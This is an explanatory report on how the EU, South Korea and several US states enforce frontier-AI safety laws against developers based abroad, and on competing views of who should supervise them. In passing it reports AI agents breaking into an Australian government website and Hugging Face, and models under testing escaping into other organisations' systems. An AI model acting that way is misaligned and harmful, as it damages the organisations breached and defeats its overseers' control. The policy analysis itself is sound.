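# Enforcing AI safety rules against developers based in another country

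## How a regulator's power reaches a company based abroad

Companies in the United States and China train most of the world's most capable AI models, and people in nearly every country use them. Companies that train such models are called frontier developers. Some governments now require frontier developers to assess whether a model could cause severe harm, publish how they manage that risk, and report serious incidents. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) found that most such risk management was still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law. The European Union and South Korea are among them, and most of the developers their laws cover are based elsewhere. Even when a developer has clearly broken a rule, a regulator in Brussels or Seoul may depend on a company or government on another continent to obtain documents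 and collect fines.

### Making rules, hearing cases and compelling

Lawyers divide a state's power over people and companies into prescription, adjudication and enforcement. The American Law Institute's *Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a standard summary of American law in this field, has a chapter on each.

Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, which is not the latest edition, lists the grounds for using it. A state may regulate conduct on its own territory, people and things present there, and its own nationals wherever they are. It may also regulate conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect at home. This last ground is called the effects doctrine, and its classic use is in antitrust. If foreign producers agree abroad to raise the price of a metal, and American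 buyers pay more as a result, American law can apply to the agreement. The Restatement places further limits on these grounds, so an effect at home does not establish jurisdiction by itself.

Jurisdiction to adjudicate is a court's power to hear a case against a particular defendant. It usually depends on some tie between the defendant and the court's territory, such as an office, a subsidiary or regular business there. The court also needs a way to deliver the case papers to the defendant.

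Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel compliance, such as by searching an office, seizing records, collecting a fine or shutting off a service. With few exceptions, it ends at the border, because one state's officials may not act on another's territory without permission.

A state's power to make rules extends much further than its power to enforce them. Its legislature can pass a law about conduct anywhere in the world, but compelling a company to obey requires buildings, staff or bank accounts within the state's reach, and those in California are under American jurisdiction. Foreign courts rarely help, since states typically do not enforce one another's penal, tax or regulatory rules. If a Californian company refuses to pay a Korean fine, Korea has to take the money from what the company holds in Korea, unless the company decides to pay so that it can stay in the Korean market.

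South Korea has already met a mild version of the problem. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies to name a domestic representative, a person or firm in Korea who deals with the government for them. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US International Trade Administration, gives the main thresholds, any one of which is enough: total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI-service revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of one million Korean users a day. *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* (이, 2026) reports that only Anthropic had completed the process by 7 August. Google had applied and was correcting its filing, and OpenAI had not finished. The ministry in charge planned to meet the companies to hear their reasons for the delay and urge them to finish.

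People in the industry told the reporter that the companies already had working contacts with the ministry and did not see the filing as urgent, and that some were waiting to see whether parliament would change the rules, so their delay should not be read as defiance. The ministry had also announced that it would generally hold off on investigations and fines for at least a year. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what Korea could compel if it tried, but it does show that a rule can bind a foreign company for more than six months with very little effect.

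### A representative on the regulator's territory

Like South Korea, the EU requires foreign developers to appoint a local representative. Its AI Act applies this requirement to providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks). According to Friedl's guide for the law firm Taylor Wessing, this authorised representative checks that the developer has drawn up the required technical documentation, keeps it available for ten years, gives regulators information when they make a reasoned request, and cooperates with any action they take. A representative who believes that the developer is breaking the Act must end the arrangement and tell the regulator why. Developers of open-source models don't need a representative unless the model is in the Act's most advanced class, "models with systemic risk".

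Requiring a foreign developer to appoint a local representative mainly helps the regulator deliver its demands, because it has someone to address them to and the developer cannot easily say they never arrived. South Korea goes further and treats any breach of the law by the representative in carrying out its tasks as the company's own, as the lawyer 이 (2026) explains in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, a column on the Korean rules. The fine for failing to appoint a representative is 20 million won (roughly $13,000), and it does not rise for repeat offences.

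But a representative gives a regulator little more to seize, particularly if it is a hired law firm that holds none of the developer's money or records. South Korea had this problem with its privacy law, which has a similar requirement to name a representative. ZDNet Korea's 이 reports that when the privacy regulator checked, 16 foreign companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had Korean subsidiaries but had named a law firm or a separate company instead. The amended privacy law requires such companies to name the subsidiary, and a bill introduced in May 2026 would also give subsidiaries priority as representatives under the AI Basic Act.

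A ministry official also told the same reporter that a company whose foreign headquarters actually runs the service should appoint a representative even if it has a Korean entity. Anthropic had opened a Seoul office in June (Nam, 2026, *Anthropic opens Seoul office to expand ties with Korean AI ecosystem*), some weeks before the ministry counted it as the only company to have complied. Korea's consumer and antitrust regulator has since added its own representative rule, with a deadline of 21 January 2027 and a three-month grace period (Lee, 2026, *Apple, Google, OpenAI face tighter FTC scrutiny over Korean representative rule*).

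### Home states and host states

A developer's home state is the country or US state where it has its headquarters. A host state is any other place where people use the developer's models or feel their effects. For OpenAI, the United States is the home state and Australia is a host state.

Australia's position shows why host countries want their own powers over foreign developers. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI notified the Australian government that an AI agent had broken into a government website. The government has only the information OpenAI chose to share about the incident, and judged it insufficient. It now plans a law that would create a new regulator and require incident reports and independent evaluations for any frontier developer that wants to do business in the country.

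The home state has far more power over a developer than a host state does, because the developer's offices, staff and usually the model itself are on its territory. A host state can ban a foreign model from its own market, but only the home state can readily stop the developer from supplying it elsewhere. In June 2026, the United States placed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, quotes a senior Korean official's warning that such controls could return at any time.

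Home and host states often have an interest in the same company and can deal with each other in several ways. One is comity, which means taking another state's interests into account before applying one's own law. For example, an antitrust authority may drop its demand that two merging companies sell a factory if the authority in their home country has already ordered a sale that fixes the problem. An authority can also ask the other state to act in its place, which lawyers call positive comity.

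A memorandum of understanding is a written arrangement between regulators to help each other. Securities regulators, for example, use one to request bank and trading records from their counterparts abroad. Such memoranda are usually not legally binding, so a regulator can refuse a request, though doing so may damage its relationship with the other regulator.

A mutual legal assistance treaty creates a binding duty to cooperate under international law. One state must collect evidence for another's criminal case unless the treaty gives it a ground to refuse.

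### Where the developers are

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are a short drive to the south. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the leading Chinese developers, are both in Hangzhou. The best-known EU developer is Mistral, in Paris.

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all have their main European subsidiaries in Dublin. Under the one-stop shop rule in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, the regulator of a company's main EU establishment is the lead authority for its cross-border cases. DeepSeek had no establishment in the EU when data protection authorities there took action against it in 2025, so it had no lead authority under this rule. A company's location within the EU matters less under the AI Act, because the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly.

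### The laws that bind developers from outside

Five laws now place safety duties on frontier developers based elsewhere, or will from January 2027. Each applies only if the developer has some connection to the jurisdiction, and the required connection varies a good deal from law to law.

William Fry's *A Practical Guide to the Extraterritorial Reach of the AI Act* explains that the EU's Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, by sale or other supply, wherever that provider is established. South Korea's AI Basic Act explicitly adopts the effects doctrine. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025) shows that it applies to activities abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea. Its safety duties cover only systems that used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, use the most advanced technology, and could gravely and widely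 affect life, physical safety or basic rights. The highest fine under the Act is 30 million won, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

American states define whom their laws cover first by the size of the model and of the company. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces a law that defines a frontier model by the same figure of 10²⁶ operations and a "large" frontier developer by annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. No clause ties either definition to California. Read literally, the law would cover a company in Hangzhou that had never sold anything in the state, and a court would have to find the limit elsewhere. New York copied both thresholds for its RAISE Act, but the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) limits the act to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the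 state. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) attaches a similar phrase only to the duty to file a disclosure statement.

| Law | Connecting factor | Start | Enforcer | Highest penalty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Placing a model on the EU market | Duties 2 Aug 2025; enforcement 2 Aug 2026 | AI Office (European Commission) | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | William Fry; Friedl |
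| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Effect on Korean market or users; revenue or user numbers for the representative duty | 22 Jan 2026; fines mostly deferred for at least a year | Ministry of Science and ICT | 30m won (about $20,000) | International Trade Administration; Cooley |
| California, SB 53 | No territorial link stated; model size, and revenue for most duties | 1 Jan 2026 | Attorney General | $1m per violation | AGORA |
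| New York, RAISE Act | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state; model size and revenue | 1 Jan 2027 | Attorney General; new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | New York State Senate |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same link, for the disclosure statement only; model size and revenue | 1 Jan 2027; frameworks and audits 1 Jan 2028 | Attorney General; state emergency management agency | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | Illinois General Assembly |

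For a developer with $10 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum fine is $300 million in the EU and about $20,000 in South Korea. New York and Illinois can also charge a large developer $1,000 for each day it has no disclosure statement on file.

The three American laws also have a gap that is especially relevant to foreign developers. All three require every frontier developer, large or small, to publish basic information about a new model and to report critical safety incidents, but their main penalties apply only to large developers. A foreign laboratory with a very big model and revenue below $500 million would have these duties but would not face those penalties for ignoring them.

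Under New York's law, the host is New York and the home is usually another US state, since most of the companies covered are based in California. Each company's disclosure statement must include the addresses of its principal place of business and its New York offices. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the deadlines for reporting a critical incident as 72 hours in New York and Illinois and 15 days in California. The host is therefore stricter on timing, and OpenAI will have to report to New York well before it has to report to California, its home state.

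American states, unlike countries, have a government above them. According to *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act* (2026), a law review article, President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that the narrower scope of New York's law may help it withstand legal challenges. No government stands above both the EU and the United States if they disagree about a developer.

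### Three older regimes

Regulators in data protection, securities and antitrust have spent decades supervising companies based abroad, and each field has tried a different approach. Data protection overlaps most with AI safety in the companies it covers, including many of the same American companies and Dublin subsidiaries, and the EU built a formal system for dividing up the cases. But a privacy regulator protects people in its territory whose data a company already holds, whereas much of what an AI regulator needs to check happens in training and testing, before anyone in the host state has used the model. Securities regulators have the most practice in obtaining evidence from each other. They can often get it from banks and brokers, which keep records of the same trades, while an AI model's test results and internal logs may exist only at the developer. The effects doctrine developed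 in antitrust, where authorities in several countries regularly review the same deal. In many of those reviews the companies must wait for approval before they merge, but none of the five AI laws makes a developer wait for a regulator's approval before it releases a model.

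## Five views on who should supervise a foreign AI developer

OpenAI has duties under the laws of California, South Korea and the EU, and will have more under those of New York and Illinois from January 2027. Officials, companies and scholars disagree about which government should have the main responsibility for supervising such a company. The European Commission acts on the belief that a jurisdiction with a large market can supervise foreign developers alone. Others would leave most supervision to the developer's home country, to informal cooperation among regulators, or to a new international body. The current US administration regards much foreign supervision of American companies as overreach. Some hold more than one of these views. The Commission, for example, enforces its own law while campaigning for a global agreement.

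### Host states can enforce alone

The Commission's case is that a developer that wants European customers has to accept European rules, wherever its engineers work. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to demand a model for evaluation, restrict its access to the EU market and fine the company behind it. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told the outlet that being based in the United States doesn't protect a developer from these powers. She added that a developer risks a fine for refusing a request for information (a formal demand for documents or answers), giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. The Commission can therefore punish a company for withholding evidence held in California without first needing that evidence to prove that a model is dangerous.

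In September 2026, a journalist asked Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier about incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes his reply that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Recall is the harshest measure in the Act, and Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised it in connection with particular incidents. The threat is hard to judge because a recall would apply only to models on the EU market, and the Commission declined to say which versions were available there.

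A host that enforces alone also needs its own experts and sources of information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a panel of 60 independent AI experts, a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford, and a secure tool that lets people who work with a developer report violations. An engineer in San Francisco could use that tool without involving the US government.

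Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, supplied the economic theory behind this view. In a 2012 article and a 2020 book, Bradford described a "Brussels effect", by which EU rules spread to the rest of the world without a treaty. Bradford gives five conditions for this effect. The EU must have a large market, the capacity to write and enforce rules, and the political will to make them strict. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move away, such as sales to consumers, and making a separate version of a product for Europe must be costly. If all five hold, companies follow the European rule worldwide because that is the cheapest way to keep their European customers.

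*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied the theory to the first draft of the AI Act. It separates a de facto effect, in which companies change the products they sell outside the EU, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy EU law. Siegmann and Anderljung thought both were likely for parts of the Act. Much of their argument for the de facto effect depends on what they call early forking. If a rule requires changing something fundamental, such as the data that goes into a system, a company that wants a non-compliant version for other markets has to split development early and maintain two sets of technology from then on. They expected an effect for medical devices and some systems that manage workers, and a weaker one for credit scoring and government uses, where markets are more regional.

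The draft they studied had no special duties for general-purpose models, though they thought such models might feel the effect too. Their reasoning fits frontier developers quite well, because training a second model just for Europe would be extremely expensive. A developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it in France has also tested it for users in Texas. However, developers can more easily limit paperwork, or the release itself, to certain regions. In July 2024 Meta withheld an upcoming image-capable version of its Llama model from the EU, blaming the unpredictability of European rules. A developer that does this loses European sales but avoids the European duty, and users elsewhere get a model that didn't have to meet European rules.

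The theory has some support in practice. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) reports research finding that nearly half the companies that cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures have no legal obligation to follow it. That suggests wide influence, but citing a law is easy and doesn't show that a company changed a product. Anthropic's decision in June 2026 to share its Mythos model with the EU is stronger evidence, because the AI Office could not yet fine anyone. The Next Web reports that the EU had been asking for access for months, though, which is a long time when the concern is a model's hacking ability. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that the AI Office expected companies to have already prepared their documentation and appointed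 a representative. Mätzler's firm represents foreign developers in the EU, so the account reflects the developers' side.

The argument works best for a very large market. A developer with $10 billion in yearly turnover, a fifth of it from the EU, would lose $2 billion a year in sales by leaving. Its maximum fine under the AI Act would be $300 million, so it would normally stay and pay. Leaving a country that provides 1% of its turnover would lose it only $100 million a year, and the cost of a separate set of tests and reports could make leaving attractive. Small host countries therefore gain most from this view if the developer follows EU rules everywhere, but they then depend on the EU having written good rules.

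Even people who want strong European enforcement doubt that the EU is ready to do it alone. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories asked the Commission to use all its powers, up to removing models from the market. They also pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. In October, the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents that the EU was looking into also raised the legal question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

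### The home state should lead and others should rely on it

One view is that the developer's home state should examine the model thoroughly and other states should rely on the result. The home state can already reach the developer's offices and staff. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and if twenty governments each examine the same one, they compete for those people and ask the developer many of the same questions. The twentieth examination may find little that the first one missed.

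Regulators in other fields have two main ways to rely on a foreign company's home rules. Under mutual recognition, two states each treat a company that meets the other's rules as having met their own. The EU's internal market has worked partly on this basis since the *Cassis de Dijon* judgment of 1979, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that Germany could not use its minimum alcohol rule to keep out a liqueur lawfully sold in France. Substituted compliance can run in one direction only. A host regulator compares a foreign company's home rules with its own and, if they achieve similar results, lets the company follow the home rules instead. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission does this for some foreign derivatives dealers. The host can usually withdraw its recognition if the home state's standards slip.

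Aviation shows both the appeal and the danger of relying on the home state. For decades, regulators around the world largely accepted the US Federal Aviation Administration's approval of Boeing aircraft, which saved each of them from repeating an expensive review. Then two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019. China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did, and the EU's regulator did its own review before letting it fly again. These hosts could act without waiting for the FAA because they had kept both the legal power to ground a foreign aircraft and enough engineers to assess one.

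Developers have asked for something similar in AI. In August 2025, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to California Governor Gavin Newsom (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He asked the state to treat a developer as compliant with state law if it had signed a parallel set of rules, such as the EU's Code of Practice, or made a safety agreement with a US federal agency, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers can follow the Code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties, and CAISI tests models for national security risks. Lehane wrote that bodies like CAISI could do "the kind of safety reviews and testing that a state simply cannot do", because some tests require secret information. In a post presenting the letter, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules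 could slow innovation without improving safety.

This is an unusual form of the home-state argument, because Lehane was asking California, OpenAI's own home state, to accept a foreign regime. The company wanted a single set of requirements and seems to have cared less about which government wrote them. The proposal also differs from substituted compliance in a way that matters for safety. A regulator that recognises foreign rules normally expects the company to obey them, whereas Lehane asked for recognition when a developer would "sign onto a parallel regulatory framework". Signing an agreement with CAISI is voluntary, and a developer faces no fine for falling short of it. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique of the letter, calls the request "a sophisticated attempt at regulatory arbitrage", meaning choosing the most convenient regulator.

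California granted only a small part of the request. SB 53, which Newsom signed the following month, lets a state office designate federal incident-reporting rules that are equivalent to California's or stricter, and a developer can then report under those. It gives no credit for signing the EU code. OpenAI's position later changed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that by August 2026 the company was asking the state for more regulation.

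The home-state view has a bigger problem with the United States, which has no federal law like the AI Act for a host to rely on. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) describes the latest federal arrangement in its title. A host could instead recognise California's SB 53, which binds developers based there, but it mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own safety plans. A home state may also go easy on a company that brings it jobs, taxes and an advantage over rival countries, particularly if most of the harm would fall abroad.

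Differences among host states would make recognition laborious even if the home state were willing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares the rules of twenty governments outside the leading group. Almost all of them deal with the same four functions of governance in similar terms, but they differ in nearly everything else, including which models they regulate. Of the seventeen that define the regulated class, fifteen use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model itself and add a numerical threshold. A home state's examination might be enough for South Korea but leave out models that another host regulates, so each host would have to make its own comparison.

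### Foreign enforcement is overreach

US Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known statement of this view at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris* quotes him as "troubled" by reports that foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws on U.S. tech companies with international footprints". He said that "America cannot and will not accept that", and called such tightening a terrible mistake for those governments' countries too.

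President Trump turned the complaint into policy ten days later. In a White House memorandum, *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion* (2025), he accused foreign governments of exerting "extraterritorial authority over American companies" and taking the companies' revenue. The House Republican Policy Committee's document of the same title summarises the response as tariffs and other measures against governments whose fines, taxes or other burdens are discriminatory or disproportionate. Trump also told officials to examine whether EU or British policies push American companies to restrict speech. This part of the argument mainly concerns rules on social media content, but it could extend to a chatbot's answers, since Vance also said in Paris that AI must stay free of ideological bias.

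A foreign regulator answers to its own voters, who gain from the fines it collects and lose little if it damages a company in another country, so it has a reason to fine too much. Fines based on worldwide turnover make this worse. If a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover takes 15% of its European revenue, and the fine is calculated partly on sales to Americans who never voted for the AI Act. *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), a commentary for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington, argues that American companies carry most of the compliance costs and the risk of fines because they are the EU's leading suppliers of AI. Nagrath says this could deter investment and help China catch up, and wants the EU to simplify its rules and cooperate more closely with Washington.

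The charge of discrimination is weaker than the complaint about cost. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to Mistral in Paris as well as to OpenAI. They affect American companies more because those companies make most of the leading models that Europeans use. The United States also applies its own law to foreign companies. American courts developed the effects doctrine over the objections of other governments, and California's SB 53 doesn't require a developer to have any link with the state. An American official who rejects every rule that applies to foreign companies would have to reject much of American law too, so the view is defensible only as an objection to rules that are too burdensome or unfairly applied.

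Trump's language about AI risk changed in the autumn of 2026, but his position on foreign and international rules did not. In September, he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme to control for the artificial intelligence", as BNN Bloomberg's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports. On 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, he said of AI that "we have to watch it" and that it had "some bad elements". In the same speech, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and promised not to let it happen, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). China's president called instead for cooperation on AI safety, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. European governments have also been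 wary of Washington's alternatives, as Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported a week earlier.

The administration objects to other governments controlling frontier models, not to government control as such. It placed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June, and The Next Web reports that the White House is asserting control over who gets access to frontier models. The administration's view may also lose support in Congress. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, and Uuk relays a *Financial Times* report that the EU hopes this will make a global agreement easier. But the president still conducts trade and foreign policy, so a friendlier Congress would not by itself end the threat of tariffs.

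### Networks of regulators can do most of the work

Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American international lawyer who later ran policy planning at the State Department, made the general case for this view in *A New World Order* (2004). Countries deal with each other through their foreign ministries, but also through what Slaughter called government networks, in which bank supervisors, competition officials, judges and police contact their foreign counterparts directly. Officials who do the same job in different countries tend to face the same problems, so they exchange information, help with one another's investigations and gradually bring their rules closer together. They don't have to wait for a parliament to ratify a treaty, and each of them still answers to a government at home. Slaughter thought these networks could help with the many problems that need governing on a global scale, without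 creating a global government, which few people want.

In banking, a standard example, supervisors from the main financial centres meet in the Basel Committee and agree on how much capital banks should hold. Their agreements have no legal force, but governments have written much of them into national law. Supervisors have a strong reason to take part, because a failing foreign bank can bring down banks at home.

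Recent AI incidents show how such a network could help. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, Australia knew only what OpenAI chose to tell it. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, where in the EU they had effects and how the companies changed their safety practices, according to a report that Uuk summarises. If the Commission could share the answers, Australia would learn more without needing any power over OpenAI. Sharing them would require an information gateway but not a treaty. An information gateway is a legal provision that lets a regulator pass confidential material to a foreign counterpart, and the subjects of an inquiry often object to such sharing.

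Governments have already linked their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, in an international network, but it fits Slaughter's argument only loosely. A bank supervisor can order a bank to open its books and can share some of what it finds, whereas most AI institutes are research bodies that cannot test a model unless its developer agrees. They can still usefully settle on common ways to measure whether a model helps with hacking. The network would come closer to Slaughter's idea if more of its members had powers like those of the AI Office.

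Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a law professor, made a more general objection in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), after studying networks of regulators in banking, securities and antitrust. He argued that because regulators answer to governments with their own interests, these networks work well when everyone gains from a common practice, and badly when one country must accept a loss for another's benefit or when members are tempted to break their promises. Supervising frontier AI involves both kinds of problem. Everyone benefits from agreeing on a test for dangerous capabilities, but an American agency that helps the EU fine an American company harms a domestic company and may anger its own president.

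The comparison of twenty governments found similarly mixed results. The governments cover similar subjects in similar wording because they drew on the same few international documents, though no treaty required them to. But they don't all regulate the same models or use the same methods, and a company can face quite different demands even in countries whose officials talk regularly.

### Only binding international rules will do

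*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) argues that regulating country by country will leave some places with weak rules and the rest with rules that don't fit together. Models cross borders easily, and the harm they cause can too, for example if someone uses a model to design a pathogen in one country and releases it in another. Its twelve authors came from universities, research institutes and Microsoft. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, now chairs the panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office.

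"International Governance of Civilian AI: A Jurisdictional Certification Approach" proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions and leave individual companies to national regulators. A group of states would found it and agree on minimum standards, which each state would write into its own law and apply to developers on its territory. The IAIO would then check whether each state had passed the necessary laws and could enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force does something similar for money laundering. It assesses how well each country's controls achieve eleven outcomes, and puts countries with weak controls on public "grey" and "black" lists.

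Trade restrictions would give a certificate its value. Certified states would refuse to import AI products from uncertified states, or goods from any country that were made using AI from an uncertified state. Suppose Germany and Japan are certified and a developer's home state is not. If a German company builds hospital software on that developer's model, Japan will refuse the software. The German company then has a reason to switch models, the developer loses customers in both countries, and the developer's government comes under pressure to raise its standards. Certified states could also stop selling advanced chips to uncertified ones.

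The proposal also addresses how to stop members from quietly dropping its trade restrictions. International agreements often fail because punishing a violator is a burden that each state would rather leave to another. Under the stronger version, a state would have to put the trade restrictions into its own law to get certified. Enforcement would then happen by default, and states that wanted to avoid it would need to agree to change the rules. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major players could start the scheme and draw in others through trade.

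As one possible set of standards, the report sketches a system of licences:

- Developers would need a licence to build and release a model above a set amount of training computation, for instance 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the Korean and Californian laws.
- Companies that train such models would need one too, which would depend on their security and their past compliance.
- Large data centres, for instance those with more than 1,000 specialised chips, would need one and could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers.

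Certification would spare a host state much of the difficulty of supervising a foreign company. Korea, for example, would need only to know whether the United States was certified and could control what entered Korea, without inspecting a laboratory in California or collecting a fine from it. The arrangement also takes account of home states' fear of espionage, because domestic regulators would deal with the laboratories and foreign inspectors would not have to see their technology. The authors still worried that some governments would use the IAIO to learn about rivals' most advanced companies.

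Trager and colleagues say in a footnote that states would follow the standards because their own interests and trade rules gave them reason to. The proposal therefore doesn't depend on a treaty that gives the IAIO legal powers, despite the title of this view. It differs from a network of regulators because states that stayed outside or fell short of the standards would face a penalty.

The strength of that penalty depends on which states are willing to impose it. The paper assumed that countries with advanced AI industries were starting to regulate them, which looked reasonable in 2023. With the United States outside the scheme, certified states would have to shut out products built on most of the leading models, at great cost to their own businesses. The paper also warned that the stronger version of the agreement could fall apart if a few key markets left. It acknowledged that import rules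 would need new methods, because software is harder to stop at a border than physical goods. Models published for anyone to download would be especially hard to keep out.

Governments have nevertheless moved towards this view in 2026. BNN Bloomberg reports that in September, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Ireland, South Africa and Turkey, urged UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. Canada has separately proposed a Technology Stability Board. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She argues that incidents such as the OpenAI agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face often cross borders and are likely to happen again. The 20 countries did not agree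 to ban imports or commit to any penalty for a state that stays out.

### Seven questions that divide the views

Each view depends on particular answers to seven questions about law and about how governments and companies behave.

| Question | Host states alone | Home state leads | Foreign overreach | Networks | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a country's law reach development and testing done elsewhere? | Yes, at least for models on its market | Only the home state's law needs to | It should not, or only narrowly | Far enough for each regulator to do its share | Not far enough without common standards |
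| Does giving one authority the lead slow enforcement? | Yes, so hosts should keep their own powers | No, or the saving in effort is worth it | Delay matters less than unfair burdens | Not if other regulators share the work | Not if an outside body checks the lead authority |
| Do cases pile up where companies choose to settle? | Not if every host can act | Perhaps, but the home state can cope | The home state should handle them anyway | Yes, but others can lend staff and expertise | Yes, unless all states meet minimum standards |
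| Can a regulator get evidence held abroad? | Yes, from the company itself | Not reliably, so the home state should collect it | Only on terms the home state accepts | Yes, through voluntary requests | Only if the home state has a firm reason to help |
| Does cooperation last when governments want different outcomes? | It doesn't need to | Yes, or hosts can withdraw recognition | The home state's interests should come first | Yes, in most cases | No, unless leaving is costly |
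| Can fines and orders bite on a company based abroad? | Yes, even if its home state retaliates | Less well than the home state's own | Yes, and they take money unfairly | Well enough, if regulators coordinate them | Too weakly without trade restrictions |
| Will states accept binding duties to cooperate? | They don't need to | Only duties to recognise each other's work | No, and they should not | They don't need to | Yes, including at least one major home state |

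## Does a country's law reach development and testing done elsewhere?

The effects doctrine would have allowed the EU to regulate how a company in San Francisco trains and tests its models. South Korea's AI Basic Act relies on that doctrine. The EU chose a narrower basis, and its AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on a model being placed on the EU market. A model that Europeans can buy clearly meets that condition. But in the summer of 2026, models that American companies were still testing got into other organisations' computer systems, and legal experts disagree about whether the EU's Act covers these incidents.

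### The Commission's powers, step by step

A guide by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, sets out the duties that the Commission can enforce. Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model counts as having systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, unless its provider can show otherwise. The figure in the Korean and Californian laws is 10²⁶.

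The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" as its first tool of choice for checking how a provider handles risk. If these conversations are not enough, the AI Office has formal powers.

| Step | Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Demand the provider's documentation or other necessary information | Whenever it needs the information to supervise the provider |
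| Evaluation | 92 | Demand access to the model and test it, or appoint independent experts to do so | The information is too thin to judge compliance, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
| Order to comply | 93 | Require the provider to meet its duties | Where necessary and appropriate |
| Risk mitigation | 93 | Require the provider to reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk in the EU |
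| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 93 | Limit the model's supply in the EU, stop it, or also disable what customers already have | Where necessary and appropriate |
| Fine | 101 | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider breaks its duties, ignores a request or measure, gives deficient answers or refuses access |

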